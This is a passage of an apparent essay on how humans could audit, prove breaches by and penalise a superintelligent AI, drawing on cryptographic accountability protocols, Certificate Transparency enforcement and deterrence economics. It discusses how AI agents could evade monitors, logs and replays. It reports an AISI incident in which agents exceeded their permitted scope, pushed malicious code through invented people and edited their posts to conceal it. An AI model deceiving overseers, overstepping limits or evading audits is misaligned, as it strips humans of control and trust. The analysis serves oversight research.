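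| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records. The size of the change made little difference to Claude's success. Newer models would probably read more carefully, but they could also write more convincing falsehoods.

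False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose a reader as good as Claude was in this experiment examines a million records, one of which is false. It would flag about 50,000 accurate records and have a roughly even chance of flagging the false one. Investigators would then have about 50,000 cases to check, and the false record might not be among them. Reading every record twice would raise the chance of detection from 49% to 74% if the two readings failed independently, but they probably wouldn't, because a falsehood that is convincing once is likely to be convincing again.

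### Re-running recorded work

A computation is easier to check than an account of events because an auditor can repeat it. If the log contains the program, the inputs and the random numbers used, the auditor can rerun the program and compare the result with the recorded one, without having to judge anyone's honesty.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed this method for enforcing rules on large AI training runs. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the run to check whether the declared data and settings lead from one snapshot to the next. A developer who trained a different model from the declared one would have trouble explaining the snapshots.

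Repeating a computation on an AI model may not reproduce the original output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. In a language model, a tiny difference may change one word, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, obtained exact repetition by fixing the model's weights, the software and the random numbers, and by running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. When the server handled several requests together, the repetition was no longer exact.

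Commercial AI services do not normally meet those conditions. When a service does not, Du and Chen remove a suspected cause of some harm, repeat the computation many times, and estimate how much the risk of harm falls. They report the cause only if the fall is large enough at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, up to one false suspicion in twenty could pass, so a thousand false suspicions could produce about 50 mistaken findings, which is too many if each led to a severe penalty. An agreement that relies on re-execution should therefore require the AI to run in a way that allows exact repetition, and both sides should accept that it will run more slowly.

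Re-running everything would take roughly as much computing power as the original work, so inspectors would probably re-run only a sample. If a training run has 1,000 segments and the AI falsified one, inspectors who re-run ten at random have a 1% chance of choosing it.

Repeating the logged work also confirms only that it took place as recorded. It can help inspectors check whether the log is complete if they know how many chips there are. For example, 1,000 chips can do 24,000 chip-hours of work in a day. If the logged computations account for only 20,000 and the chips were never idle, the AI used the other 4,000 for something it didn't log. This accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so it would miss the machines behind the shell company. Du and Chen's guarantees depend on a similar assumption about messages, that agents influence one another only through the recorded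 channel. The auditor can't see influence by any other route.

Much of what an AI does under an agreement can't be repeated. Auditors can feed the model a negotiator's recorded words and check whether it gives the recorded reply, but they can't rerun the negotiator to find out what she would have done if the AI had answered differently. The AI might also object to being re-run, because the auditor would need a working copy of it and could use that copy for other purposes.

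### Seeing an action without understanding it

Auditors of a superintelligence could have a complete and truthful log and still not understand what the AI is doing. A weak chess player watching a grandmaster sees every move, but may not understand why the grandmaster moved a pawn until the attack it prepared arrives fifteen moves later. Similarly, auditors might read that the AI bought a small chemical company, rewrote a piece of traffic software and recommended a candidate for a research post, and have no idea whether these actions are part of one plan.

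Du and Chen consider rules for judging an agent only by its own recorded conduct and the information it received. They prove that wherever an agent can follow all its duties and still make an honest mistake, no such rule can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. A rule that caught every such output would have to decide the correct answer to the agent's task. An auditor who wants to tell a superintelligence's bad advice from good may therefore need to be able to work out the good advice independently.

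The difficulty is smaller where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm the two prime factors of an RSA number by multiplying them, without knowing how the AI found them. No such check exists for a proposed reform of the banking system. The AI may have chosen the reform because it is the best one or because it will be useful to the AI later, and the text could be the same in both cases.

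An auditor who checks only final results can miss violations that happened earlier. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, points out that a harness can return a correct and harmless answer after accessing forbidden resources or passing information to the wrong agent. An auditor therefore has to follow the whole course of the work, which is where a superintelligence would be hardest to follow.

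Readers also tend to accept a plausible account. In the *Hearsay* experiment, AI readers understood the records fairly well: in 74 to 91% of runs, they named the fault the agent had been working on. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Giving them the independent ledger didn't help them name the fault more often. As Dai and colleagues note, much of what readers quoted from the ledger was again the agent's own words, and a ledger can show that the agent wrote those words but not that they are true.

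The question asked also affects whether a reader catches a false record. When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, it quoted the invention as the agent's own report every time, but it flagged all 14 when they asked whether the record was faithful. Auditors should ask directly about deception, although doing so also led Claude to doubt 5 of 13 honest records.

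Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives auditors some help. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of the log because its form varies between models and providers may forbid customers to store it. For an agreement with a powerful AI, the reasoning seems too valuable to discard, but it would be unwise to rely on it. A superintelligence might not reason in readable words, or might tailor what it writes to the auditor.

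The terms of the agreement can help auditors more. Auditors can apply a rule such as "Run only in the agreed data centres" without understanding why the AI wanted to run elsewhere. To apply "Do not manipulate voters", they would have to understand the purpose and effect of every conversation. Humans could also require the AI to explain each important action in advance and treat an unexplained one as a breach. They would then lose the benefit of any plan too complicated to explain, and would still need a way to tell a true explanation from a merely convincing one.

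### What outside investigators could see in 2026

Auditors of today's AI companies already face milder versions of these problems, and the companies also decide how much they may see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the research group METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Other reviewers have had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could test whether the company's argument was coherent but not whether the report had left something out.

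METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its investigators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for the report's conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and even with better access the investigators remained uncertain what it meant, as did Anthropic's own researchers. An agreement with a superintelligence would need auditors whom both sides trust to see secrets, or the public would have to accept the verdict without being able to check it.

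The claims auditors most want to support are also the hardest to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues to build more advanced models. One is that the model never attempted to subvert its developers while in use inside the company. This claim covers every action the model took, so by Zhao's argument the developer can't support it from a log that may have gaps.

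The systems that developers use to watch for such attempts have weaknesses too. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system and found new vulnerabilities. In another post that month, METR argued that, as AIs start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should give the tools that record agents' actions the same protection as any other critical security system.

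In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits in the ordinary sense. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who can rely on long-established accounting standards, an auditor of AI conduct has to help invent the standards while applying them.

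An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives an idea of what an investigation can establish after the event. AISI had run a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using AI agents based on seven models. The agents had internet access, and some of their safety filters were switched off. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then spent hours and days reviewing the transcripts using automated scans and expert readers.

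The investigators found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

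The reconstruction succeeded in several ways. The institute had transcripts of all 122 runs, could compare them with network traffic and activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and could sort the actions by model and run. But the discovery began with a general security alarm. Nobody had been watching the exercise as it ran, and the behaviour had started three days before the alarm. If the agents had caused no unusual traffic, the institute might have read the transcripts much later or not at all. It has since begun to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

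AISI reported mixed evidence on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people or thought they were part of the exercise. The agent's belief does not affect whether it broke a rule such as "never submit malicious code to an outside project", but it matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do next.

AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project. Researchers could test whether a model thought its targets were fictional by replaying the scenario and telling it that they are real. If it attacked just as often, that would count against the idea that it had attacked only because it thought they were fictional, unless it didn't believe the researchers. If it attacked less, it might only have recognised the replay as a test. A superintelligence would probably be very good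 at recognising a replay, so its good behaviour in one would be weak evidence of how it had behaved when it thought nobody was looking.

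## Proving who broke the terms and imposing a penalty

An auditor who finds the secret rental must still convince other people, and *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) shows why this is hard. If Alice cheats Bob and he notices, nobody else can tell whether she cheated or he is framing her, because he could have made up the record of their dealing himself. She loses only his good opinion. This favors the stronger party. A citizen who catches a large company cheating will get no compensation if she can't prove it, and humans who accuse a superintelligence may be in the same position.

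Evidence of a breach should convince a third party who trusts neither side, and nobody should be able to fabricate it against a party that kept the terms. The AI needs this protection as much as humans do. If humans could frame the AI whenever they liked, it might suffer the penalty even after keeping every term, so the penalty would give it little reason to keep them.

### Proof by replaying the log

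*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that produces such evidence in networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each computer, or *node*, logs the messages it sends and receives in a hash chain. The sender attaches a signed copy of its log's newest hash to every message, and the receiver returns a signed copy of its own newest hash with its acknowledgement. Each node then holds the other's signature on a log that contains the message. If a node later produces a log without that message, its signature proves that it changed the log.

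Every node also has witnesses, other nodes that collect these signed hashes and regularly request the full log. A witness feeds the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If they differ, the node broke the rules. The witness can send the log and the signature to anyone else, who can run the same check.

Suppose a node with 10 units of storage promises 8 to one customer and 5 to another. Each promise looks legitimate to the customer who received it. To hide the conflict, the node would have to show each customer a different log, but the witnesses' signed hashes would expose this split view.

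Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- *Completeness*: if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually have proof against one of the culprits, or will suspect it permanently. The culprits include accomplices who passed on the faulty node's messages.
- *Accuracy*: no correct node will ever have proof against another correct node, or suspect it permanently.

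Other nodes can only suspect a node that doesn't answer, because it may be slow or have a bad connection. They can refuse to deal with it until it answers. Humans could likewise suspend cooperation with an AI that ignores its auditors, without first proving that it broke the agreement.

Any correct node can check PeerReview's evidence, so the system needs no official judge. But it assumes that messages eventually arrive, that nobody can forge a signature, that each key belongs to one identifiable node, and that a node and its witnesses are never all faulty. Haeberlen and colleagues' formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance that any node has only faulty witnesses if a tenth of 1,000 nodes are faulty and each node has nine witnesses. But the formula treats faults as independent, and a superintelligence that can break into one witness's computer can probably break into the others.

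The system also requires that the same inputs always give the same outputs, and that witnesses have a reference copy that defines correct behaviour. Nobody has a reference copy of an AI that keeps its agreements, and anyone who had one could run it instead. Replaying the actual AI would show only that its program produced the recorded actions, which would also be true if the AI had broken the agreement. The method is better suited to the simpler software around an AI, such as programs that log its actions or limit its spending.

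Accountability enforces only the rules as written. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network whose members may choose how much space to contribute. If the rules allow them to contribute nothing, the system cannot expose freeloaders who do so. They add that accountability is not enough by itself when a fault causes serious, irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file.

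### A judge with rules for assigning blame

In *Accountability*, Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a more general definition and applied it to contract signing, voting and auctions. It centres on a *judge*, a procedure that examines what happened and names the parties to blame. A protocol's designers write rules of the form "if this happens, blame these parties" and build a judge to match. The judge must be *fair*, meaning that it never blames a party who followed the protocol, and *complete*, meaning that it blames the parties the rules require whenever a listed failure occurs. In their analysis, they found that one existing protocol was unusable in practice, and they proposed a fix.

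Such a judge is only as good as its rules, which somebody has to write for every kind of failure. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) argues that a log alone cannot justify a verdict, because the judge also has to know which recorded actions caused the violation. Suppose one AI files a report in the wrong format on the day that another secretly rents machines. Both departed from the agreed procedure, but only the secret rental caused the breach.

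Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, count a deviation as misbehaviour only if it causes a violation. They prove that, under realistic assumptions, no judge can identify everyone who misbehaved, because parties can privately make their conduct depend on one another's, for example by breaking a rule only after a secret signal. They also show that a judge can meet a weaker standard, under which everyone it names did deviate but some culprits may escape. For an agreement with many AIs, this standard would protect the innocent but could miss some conspirators.

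An auditor can sometimes establish that a violation occurred without being able to identify the violator. *Honorific Security* (2025) points out this weakness in an earlier scheme for auditing joint computations and warns that the scheme may deter too little. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2012), in *Accountability and Identifiability*, define accountability without requiring identification. Under their definition, a party is accountable if, whenever it violates a policy, it is or could be punished, and the punishment may be automatic. Automatic forfeiture of a deposit wouldqualify even if nobody learned who had paid it.

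### A certificate of cheating

Asharov and Orlandi solve Bob's problem with two procedures. When Bob detects cheating, *Blame* turns his record of the dealing into a certificate. Anyone with the certificate and a public register of signature keys can then run *Judgement*, without questioning either side. It outputs the cheater's identity, or "none" if the certificate is invalid. As long as signatures are secure, nobody can produce a valid certificate against an honest party.

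Even if Alice signs every message, she can cheat without leaving Bob proof. Suppose Bob tests her by asking her to open one of two sealed boxes, and she has cheated in box 2. If he chooses box 2, she can break off and blame a bad connection, which leaves him with a suspicion but no certificate. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with *signed oblivious transfer*. Alice supplies signed contents for both boxes, and Bob receives only the contents of the box he chose, without Alice learning which it was. She therefore has to decide whether to break off before she knows whether he would catch her. The signature also covers the box number, so she can't pass off the contents of one box as those of the other.

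Auditors could apply the same idea to an AI by making it hand over signed, sealed versions of all its records before it learns which ones they will open. The certificate must also not reveal the accuser's secrets. Otherwise, a company that discovered a breach might keep quiet to protect its own confidential data.

Secure signatures do not prevent every frame-up. Du and Chen describe an attack that uses only genuine messages. For example, a malicious agent in a factory might send a dangerous command only when an innocent agent has sent a routine message, and cite that message as its reason. The accident would not have happened without the routine message, so a judge who looks only at causes would blame both agents. Du and Chen's rule therefore allows a conviction only if the agent's own signed conduct also broke a duty that the parties had registered beforehand. They prove that an agent that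 fulfills its duties is then safe from conviction, provided that nobody steals its signing key. This protection requires duties precise enough to check, and "Do not manipulate voters" is too vague.

### How public logs police web certificates

The best-tested system that combines public logs with a penalty is *Certificate Transparency*, which helps protect connections to websites. A browser connecting to a bank has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The website sends a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a public key. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that is supposed to check who controls the name, signs the file. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities its browser trusts. Any authority on the list can generally issue a certificate for any website, so a single careless or compromised authority can put users across the web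 at risk.

In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack prompted engineers at Google to design a system of public logs, which became a published standard in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The authority submits a new certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate soon, currently within 24 hours.
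3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate.
4. Browsers reject a certificate without enough timestamps, usually from at least two logs.
5. Website owners, or services that they pay, search the logs for certificates in their names.

The logs are Merkle trees, so outsiders can detect later edits. Browsers that reject unlogged certificates also help keep the logs complete. An authority can still issue a certificate secretly, but it won't work in those browsers. Chrome has applied this rule to all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since February 2025.

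A wrongly issued certificate is also good evidence against its issuer, because it bears the issuer's signature and published industry rules require the issuer to have checked that the applicant controlled the domain name. A website owner could falsely deny requesting the certificate, but the issuer should then be able to produce a record of its check.

### Three issuers and their penalties

Browser makers can punish an authority by removing it from their lists, which makes its certificates nearly worthless. Google did this to Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015, Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, and Google required it to log every new certificate from June 2016 onward. In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to other questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust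 Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security problems at those organisations.

Google took Symantec off the list gradually, so that websites could replace their certificates. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, in April 2018 Chrome 66 began rejecting certificates issued before June 2016, which were the riskiest and predated the logging requirement. Google had originally proposed to reject them in August 2017. In October 2018, Chrome 70 extended the ban to all certificates from Symantec's old system. By then, Symantec had chosen to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

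On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would block new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, starting in November. Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's reasons, which included a pattern of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traces Entrust's persistent problems back to 2020. Google explained that Chrome uses the logs' timestamps to decide which certificates are new, so Entrust could not avoid the ban by backdating certificates.

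Logs are less useful when nobody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Fina entered the certificates in the public logs, but nobody noticed them until September 2025.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) accepts part of the blame. The company runs a monitoring service that warns its customers about such certificates, but it did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not turned on alerts for all of its own domain names, because it received more alerts than its staff could review. It then misfiled two outside reports before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team.

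Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025), posted on a Mozilla mailing list, set out the evidence and the rules that Fina had apparently broken. Three of the certificates were still valid. Within two days, other readers had searched the logs and found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address that belongs to Oracle. Fina said that it had issued the twelve certificates for internal tests, entered the address by mistake and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys were gone, but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

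Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products had never trusted Fina by default, so mainly users of Microsoft's list were at risk. Microsoft blocked the individual certificates, a much milder measure than removing an authority. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and most programs that look up internet addresses would still have accepted them.

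| Case | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Public post, 19 January 2017 | Chrome begins rejecting all its old certificates, about 23 October 2018 | 21 months |
| Entrust | Persistent problems begin, 2020 | Google announces the penalty, 27 June 2024 | About 4 years |
| Entrust | Google's announcement | Chrome blocks new certificates, 12 November 2024 | 4½ months |
| Fina | First certificate, 18 February 2024 | First public report, 1 September 2025 | 18 months |
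| Fina | Cloudflare alerts Microsoft, 3 September 2025 | Microsoft reports that it is blocking the certificates, same day | 9 hours |

The cryptography caused hardly any of these delays. In Fina's case, it took time for someone to notice certificates that anyone could have looked up. Entrust's case was drawn out mostly by years of complaints and promises, and Symantec's by debate and efforts to spare innocent websites. Better monitoring could speed up detection, and AI systems that read the logs would help. But enforcers would probably still hesitate to punish a violator that many people rely on. If hospitals and power grids ran on a superintelligence, withdrawing it might take longer than withdrawing Symantec's certificates.

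### Why the penalty works

Browser makers can punish a certificate authority by refusing its certificates, which leaves it with little to sell. They can carry out this threat because other authorities offer the same product. Humans who depended on a single superintelligence would have no substitute for it.

Symantec could argue about the timetable, but it could not take over Chrome or stop Google from releasing version 70. But an AI that can break into its overseers' computers might be able to prevent its own punishment.

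An authority also hopes to sell certificates next year, so losing the browsers' trust costs it more than it could normally gain from a bad certificate today. An authority that could make one enormous gain and then leave the business would have much less to fear. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that public logs and penalties can discipline firms that depend on their enforcers, but little evidence about a violator that could escape this dependence.

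### Which AI is to blame

A certificate's signature identifies the authority that issued it, but it is much harder to establish which AI took an action. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The AI agent that approved this gave only a build number that nobody recognises, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

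Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. *Thin identification* ties an AI's action to the human responsible for it. *Thick identification* separates AIs from one another as agents with stable goals of their own. They argue that the law will need both, because humans often can't foresee or monitor what their AIs do. If a shop employee commits murder, the shop may be liable, but the law also punishes the employee, who could have chosen not to commit it. Penalizing an AI in the same way requires thick identification, because a penalty on the wrong AI will not deter the guilty one.

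Suppose one of 1,000 copies of an AI made the secret rental. Deleting that copy may be no real penalty, because it might have shut down that evening anyway, and the other 999 can pursue the same goal. Withdrawing the whole version would hurt that goal, and may also be a sensible precaution, since identical copies would probably act alike in the same situation. But if a user had tricked that one copy into making the rental, the penalty would fall on 999 copies that had done nothing wrong, and on everyone who relied on them.

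The developer may also have retrained the model since the breach. Penalising the new version would have deterred the old one only if the old one cared what happened to its successor. Humans may share the blame. The operator is responsible if she ordered the rental, and the developer is responsible if it knew the model was prone to such breaches and released it anyway.

An agreement could avoid much of this by stating in advance that a superintelligence is answerable for all its copies and successors. The AI would then have a reason to supervise them, and auditors would not need to work out which copy had acted. However, anyone who stole one copy could get all the others penalized, so the agreement would need a procedure for proving a theft. For the humans involved, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly suggests assigning accountability to roles beforehand instead of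 relying on finding one decisive culprit.

It also recommends a separate identifier for each running copy, so that investigators can tell identical agents apart. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would link each agent's identifier cryptographically to its model version and settings, and name a human owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter legal test. A reliable path must lead from the action to one definite legal person, and investigators may follow it only through due process.

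An agent that wants to avoid blame won't volunteer its identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace it through the company that hosts the model. Investigators plant a *canary*, a recognisable marker, in material the agent will read, and the company uses the marker to find the session and the customer's account. This method needs the company's cooperation, so it would not work on an AI running on machines it had secretly rented. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identifiers would be effective or practical at scale.

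Identifiers also have to be hard to discard or share. Haeberlen and colleagues observe that a faulty node could escape responsibility by taking a new identity. A copy of an AI could also share its signing key with another copy, and the signature would then not show which copy was responsible. The logs may also not be enough to determine who was at fault. Du and Chen cite a benchmark of failures in teams of AI agents on which the best AI judges named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. In Du and Chen's own tests, such judges always blamed someone, even for accidents.

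Arbel and colleagues propose to identify AIs by the property they control. An *algorithmic corporation* would have human owners and AI managers, and could make contracts or spend its money only with a secure digital certificate. The managers would need its money and computing power for their goals, so they would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Corporations whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would have fairly stable goals and assets that a court could seize, whatever AI copies and versions they used internally.

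Nobody has yet tested this prediction, and it depends on AIs needing legal permission to hold and use resources, much as certificate authorities need browsers to trust them. An AI that could steal computing power and defend it would not need a corporation, so a court could not threaten it by seizing one.

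## When the prospect of punishment deters

A court that can seize an AI's assets gives it a reason to keep its agreements only if the AI expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain. Becker (1968) analysed human crime in these terms in *Crime and punishment*. Spending on police and courts raises the chance that an offence leads to a conviction, the law sets the size of the punishment, and a rational offender weighs both against the gain.

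### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the AI would gain G from the secret rental. With probability p, auditors find the breach and prove it in time to act, and the AI loses its gain and pays a further penalty S. With probability 1 − p, it keeps G. On average, the breach is worth

(1 − p)G − pS

Suppose an AI's payoff is zero if it keeps the agreement, G if it breaks it undetected, and −S if it breaks it and is caught. If the chance of catching a violation is p, the AI does at least as well by complying when pS ≥ (1 − p)G, so the smallest penalty that deters is G(1 − p)/p. This equals the gain when the chance is one in two and nine times the gain when it is one in ten.

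Often nobody can take the gain back. The AI might have used the rented machines to work out a rival's trade secret, and a court can't realistically order it to forget the secret. The breach is then worth G − pS to the AI, where G is the gain, p is the probability of punishment, and S is the penalty. To deter the breach, S must be at least G/p.

| Chance of proof and penalty (p) | Smallest penalty if the AI loses its gain | Smallest penalty if the AI keeps its gain |
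|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11G | 1.11G |
| 0.5 | G | 2G |
| 0.1 | 9G | 10G |
| 0.01 | 99G | 100G |
| 0.001 | 999G | 1,000G |

The last row matches the earlier example of an auditor who samples 1,000 entries from a log of a million.

The probability p depends on more than finding the breach. Suppose four things must happen, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened: the log records the rental, auditors find it, they can prove who did it, and somebody imposes the penalty. Then p is about 41%, so the penalty must be at least 1.44G. Human societies often achieve a lower p. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites figures from New South Wales, where authorities start legal action within 90 days for about 21% of thefts from a person. Even if every such action ended in conviction, the penalty would have to be 3.8 times the gain.

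Wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence. If an AI that keeps its agreement faces a chance q of the same penalty, the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ (1 − p)G. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the smallest penalty that deters rises from G to 1.25G.

Since the AI acts on its own estimate of p, a bluff works as long as the AI believes it. A superintelligence would probably estimate p better than its auditors, so humans should not count on bluffing.

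### Limits on severe penalties

A violator can lose only what it has, which limits how much money can be saved by auditing rarely and threatening enormous penalties instead. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the *judgment-proof problem*. Someone who owns $10,000 has no more to fear from a $1 million judgment than from a $10,000 one, and so has too little reason to avoid causing the larger harm.

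If W is everything the AI could lose, S can't exceed W, and the condition becomes a minimum for p:

p ≥ G/(G + W)

To deter an AI that stands to gain as much from breaking an agreement as it could lose, the probability of punishment, p, must be at least 50%. If the gain is nine times as large as the possible loss, p must be at least 90%, and if it is 99 times as large, at least 99%. Giving the AI more to lose lowers the required p, which is one argument for offering it generous terms.

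Repeated fines can weaken deterrence because each one leaves the violator with less to lose. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study services that sell answers from a named AI model in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. The provider puts down a deposit, and the service re-runs a random sample of requests to check that the provider did not substitute a cheaper model. Suppose the deposit is $1,000, the service checks 1% of answers, and it takes 20% of the remaining deposit for each cheat it finds. The expected penalty for the first cheat is 1% of $200, or $2, which is just enough to deter a provider who would save $2 by cheating. After one fine, the deposit is $800 and the expected penalty is $1.60, so cheating is profitable every time from then on because it still saves $2.

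Shang and colleagues estimate that on three existing services, a provider who always cheated would earn roughly 1.5 to 8% more than an honest one, even though the penalty looks large enough to deter cheating on any single answer. Taking the whole deposit at the first proven offence would remove that advantage.

Imposing the maximum penalty for a small offence creates another problem. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued that penalties should preserve *marginal deterrence*, a reason to prefer a lesser offence to a greater one. Suppose the agreement prescribes permanent shutdown both for filing a report late and for secretly renting machines. An AI that has already filed late, and expects auditors to notice, has nothing to lose by renting the machines. The penalty for lateness also gives an AI a strong reason to hide an honest mistake.

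Marginal deterrence gives an AI that is going to breach an agreement a reason to choose a small breach over a large one. To preserve it, the expected penalties must differ by at least as much as the gains. Suppose a small breach would gain the AI 1 unit, a large one would gain it 50, and each has a 0.5 chance of being punished. The penalties must then differ by at least 98 units, so if the AI has only 110 units to lose, the penalty for the small breach can be at most 12. Humans therefore can't make up for weak auditing by threatening the maximum penalty for every breach.

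### The need for a next round

Part of what a violator stands to lose may be the agreement itself. Suppose the AI gains b from the agreement in every round, say every month, and humans will end it for good after a proven breach. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives to the next round compared with the present one. The future rounds are then worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). If the AI would keep its gain from a breach, compliance pays when

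pδb/(1 − δ) ≥ G

If one breach gains as much as nine rounds of the agreement, δ must be at least 0.9 when proof is certain, 0.947 when the probability of proof, p, is one half, and 0.989 when p is one in ten.

δ, which economists usually describe as patience, also includes the chance that there will be a next round. Shang and colleagues use values between 0.92 and 0.98 per day for the providers in their study, mainly because a provider may leave the service. Ordinary impatience of 5 to 10% a year would alone give a daily value above 0.9997. Even a very patient AI has little to lose if it expects its developer to replace it next month, unless it cares what happens to its successor. A believable human promise to keep the AI running would raise δ.

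A known end date would undermine the agreement. If both sides know that it ends after round 100, no later reward can discourage a breach in round 100. Both sides then expect a breach in that round whatever happens in round 99, so they have no reason to comply in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An open-ended agreement avoids this, but only while the AI still gains from it. An AI that learns to supply its own electricity and chips has a smaller b every year, and a breach that wins outright leaves no later round in which to punish it.

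A more patient provider can be harder to deter when a breach costs only part of the deposit, because a provider who stays longer can profit from cheating for longer. In the example with a 1% check rate and fines of 20% of the deposit, Shang and colleagues' formula puts the required deposit 3.8% above the one-round minimum when the discount factor δ is 0.95, and at about three times that minimum when δ is 0.999.

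### Cheating at a known risk

Cryptographers have designed protocols for a party that weighs the risk of exposure. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell call this party a *covert adversary*, meaning one that is willing to do anything but would rather not be caught. Earlier protocols had mostly assumed either a party that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can, or one that will do anything, whether or not it is caught. Protocols for the first kind are efficient but give weak protection, and those for the second were too slow for most practical uses.

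Suppose two companies want to learn which made the higher bid without revealing the bids. The first company turns the comparison into an encrypted program, called a *garbled circuit*, and the second company runs it. The first could cheat by sending a circuit that reveals its rival's bid. In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, the first company must therefore send two circuits. The second opens one at random to inspect it and runs the other. If one circuit is rigged, the second company has a 1/2 chance of opening it. With ten circuits, it can open nine and run the last, which raises the chance of finding a single rigged circuit to 9/10.

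Aumann and Lindell call the guaranteed minimum chance of detection the *deterrence factor*, ε. They define it per attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats in 1% of runs cannot be caught in more than 1% of them. If a party caught cheating loses its gain, deterrence requires a further penalty equal to that gain when ε is 1/2, but only a ninth of it when ε is 9/10. Raising ε to 99% this way would take a hundred circuits.

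They stress that this guarantee does not prevent successful cheating. A company that sends one rigged circuit out of two will learn its rival's bid about half the time. Under the strongest of their three definitions, a cheat that is caught learns nothing, but under the weaker two it may still learn the secret. The protocol therefore deters only a party that minds being caught, and a company that plans to win this auction and close next week might take the risk.

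The method needs spare copies to open, but the secret rental happens only once. Auditors must therefore raise p, the probability of detection, by other means, such as independent records.

### What an AI could mind losing

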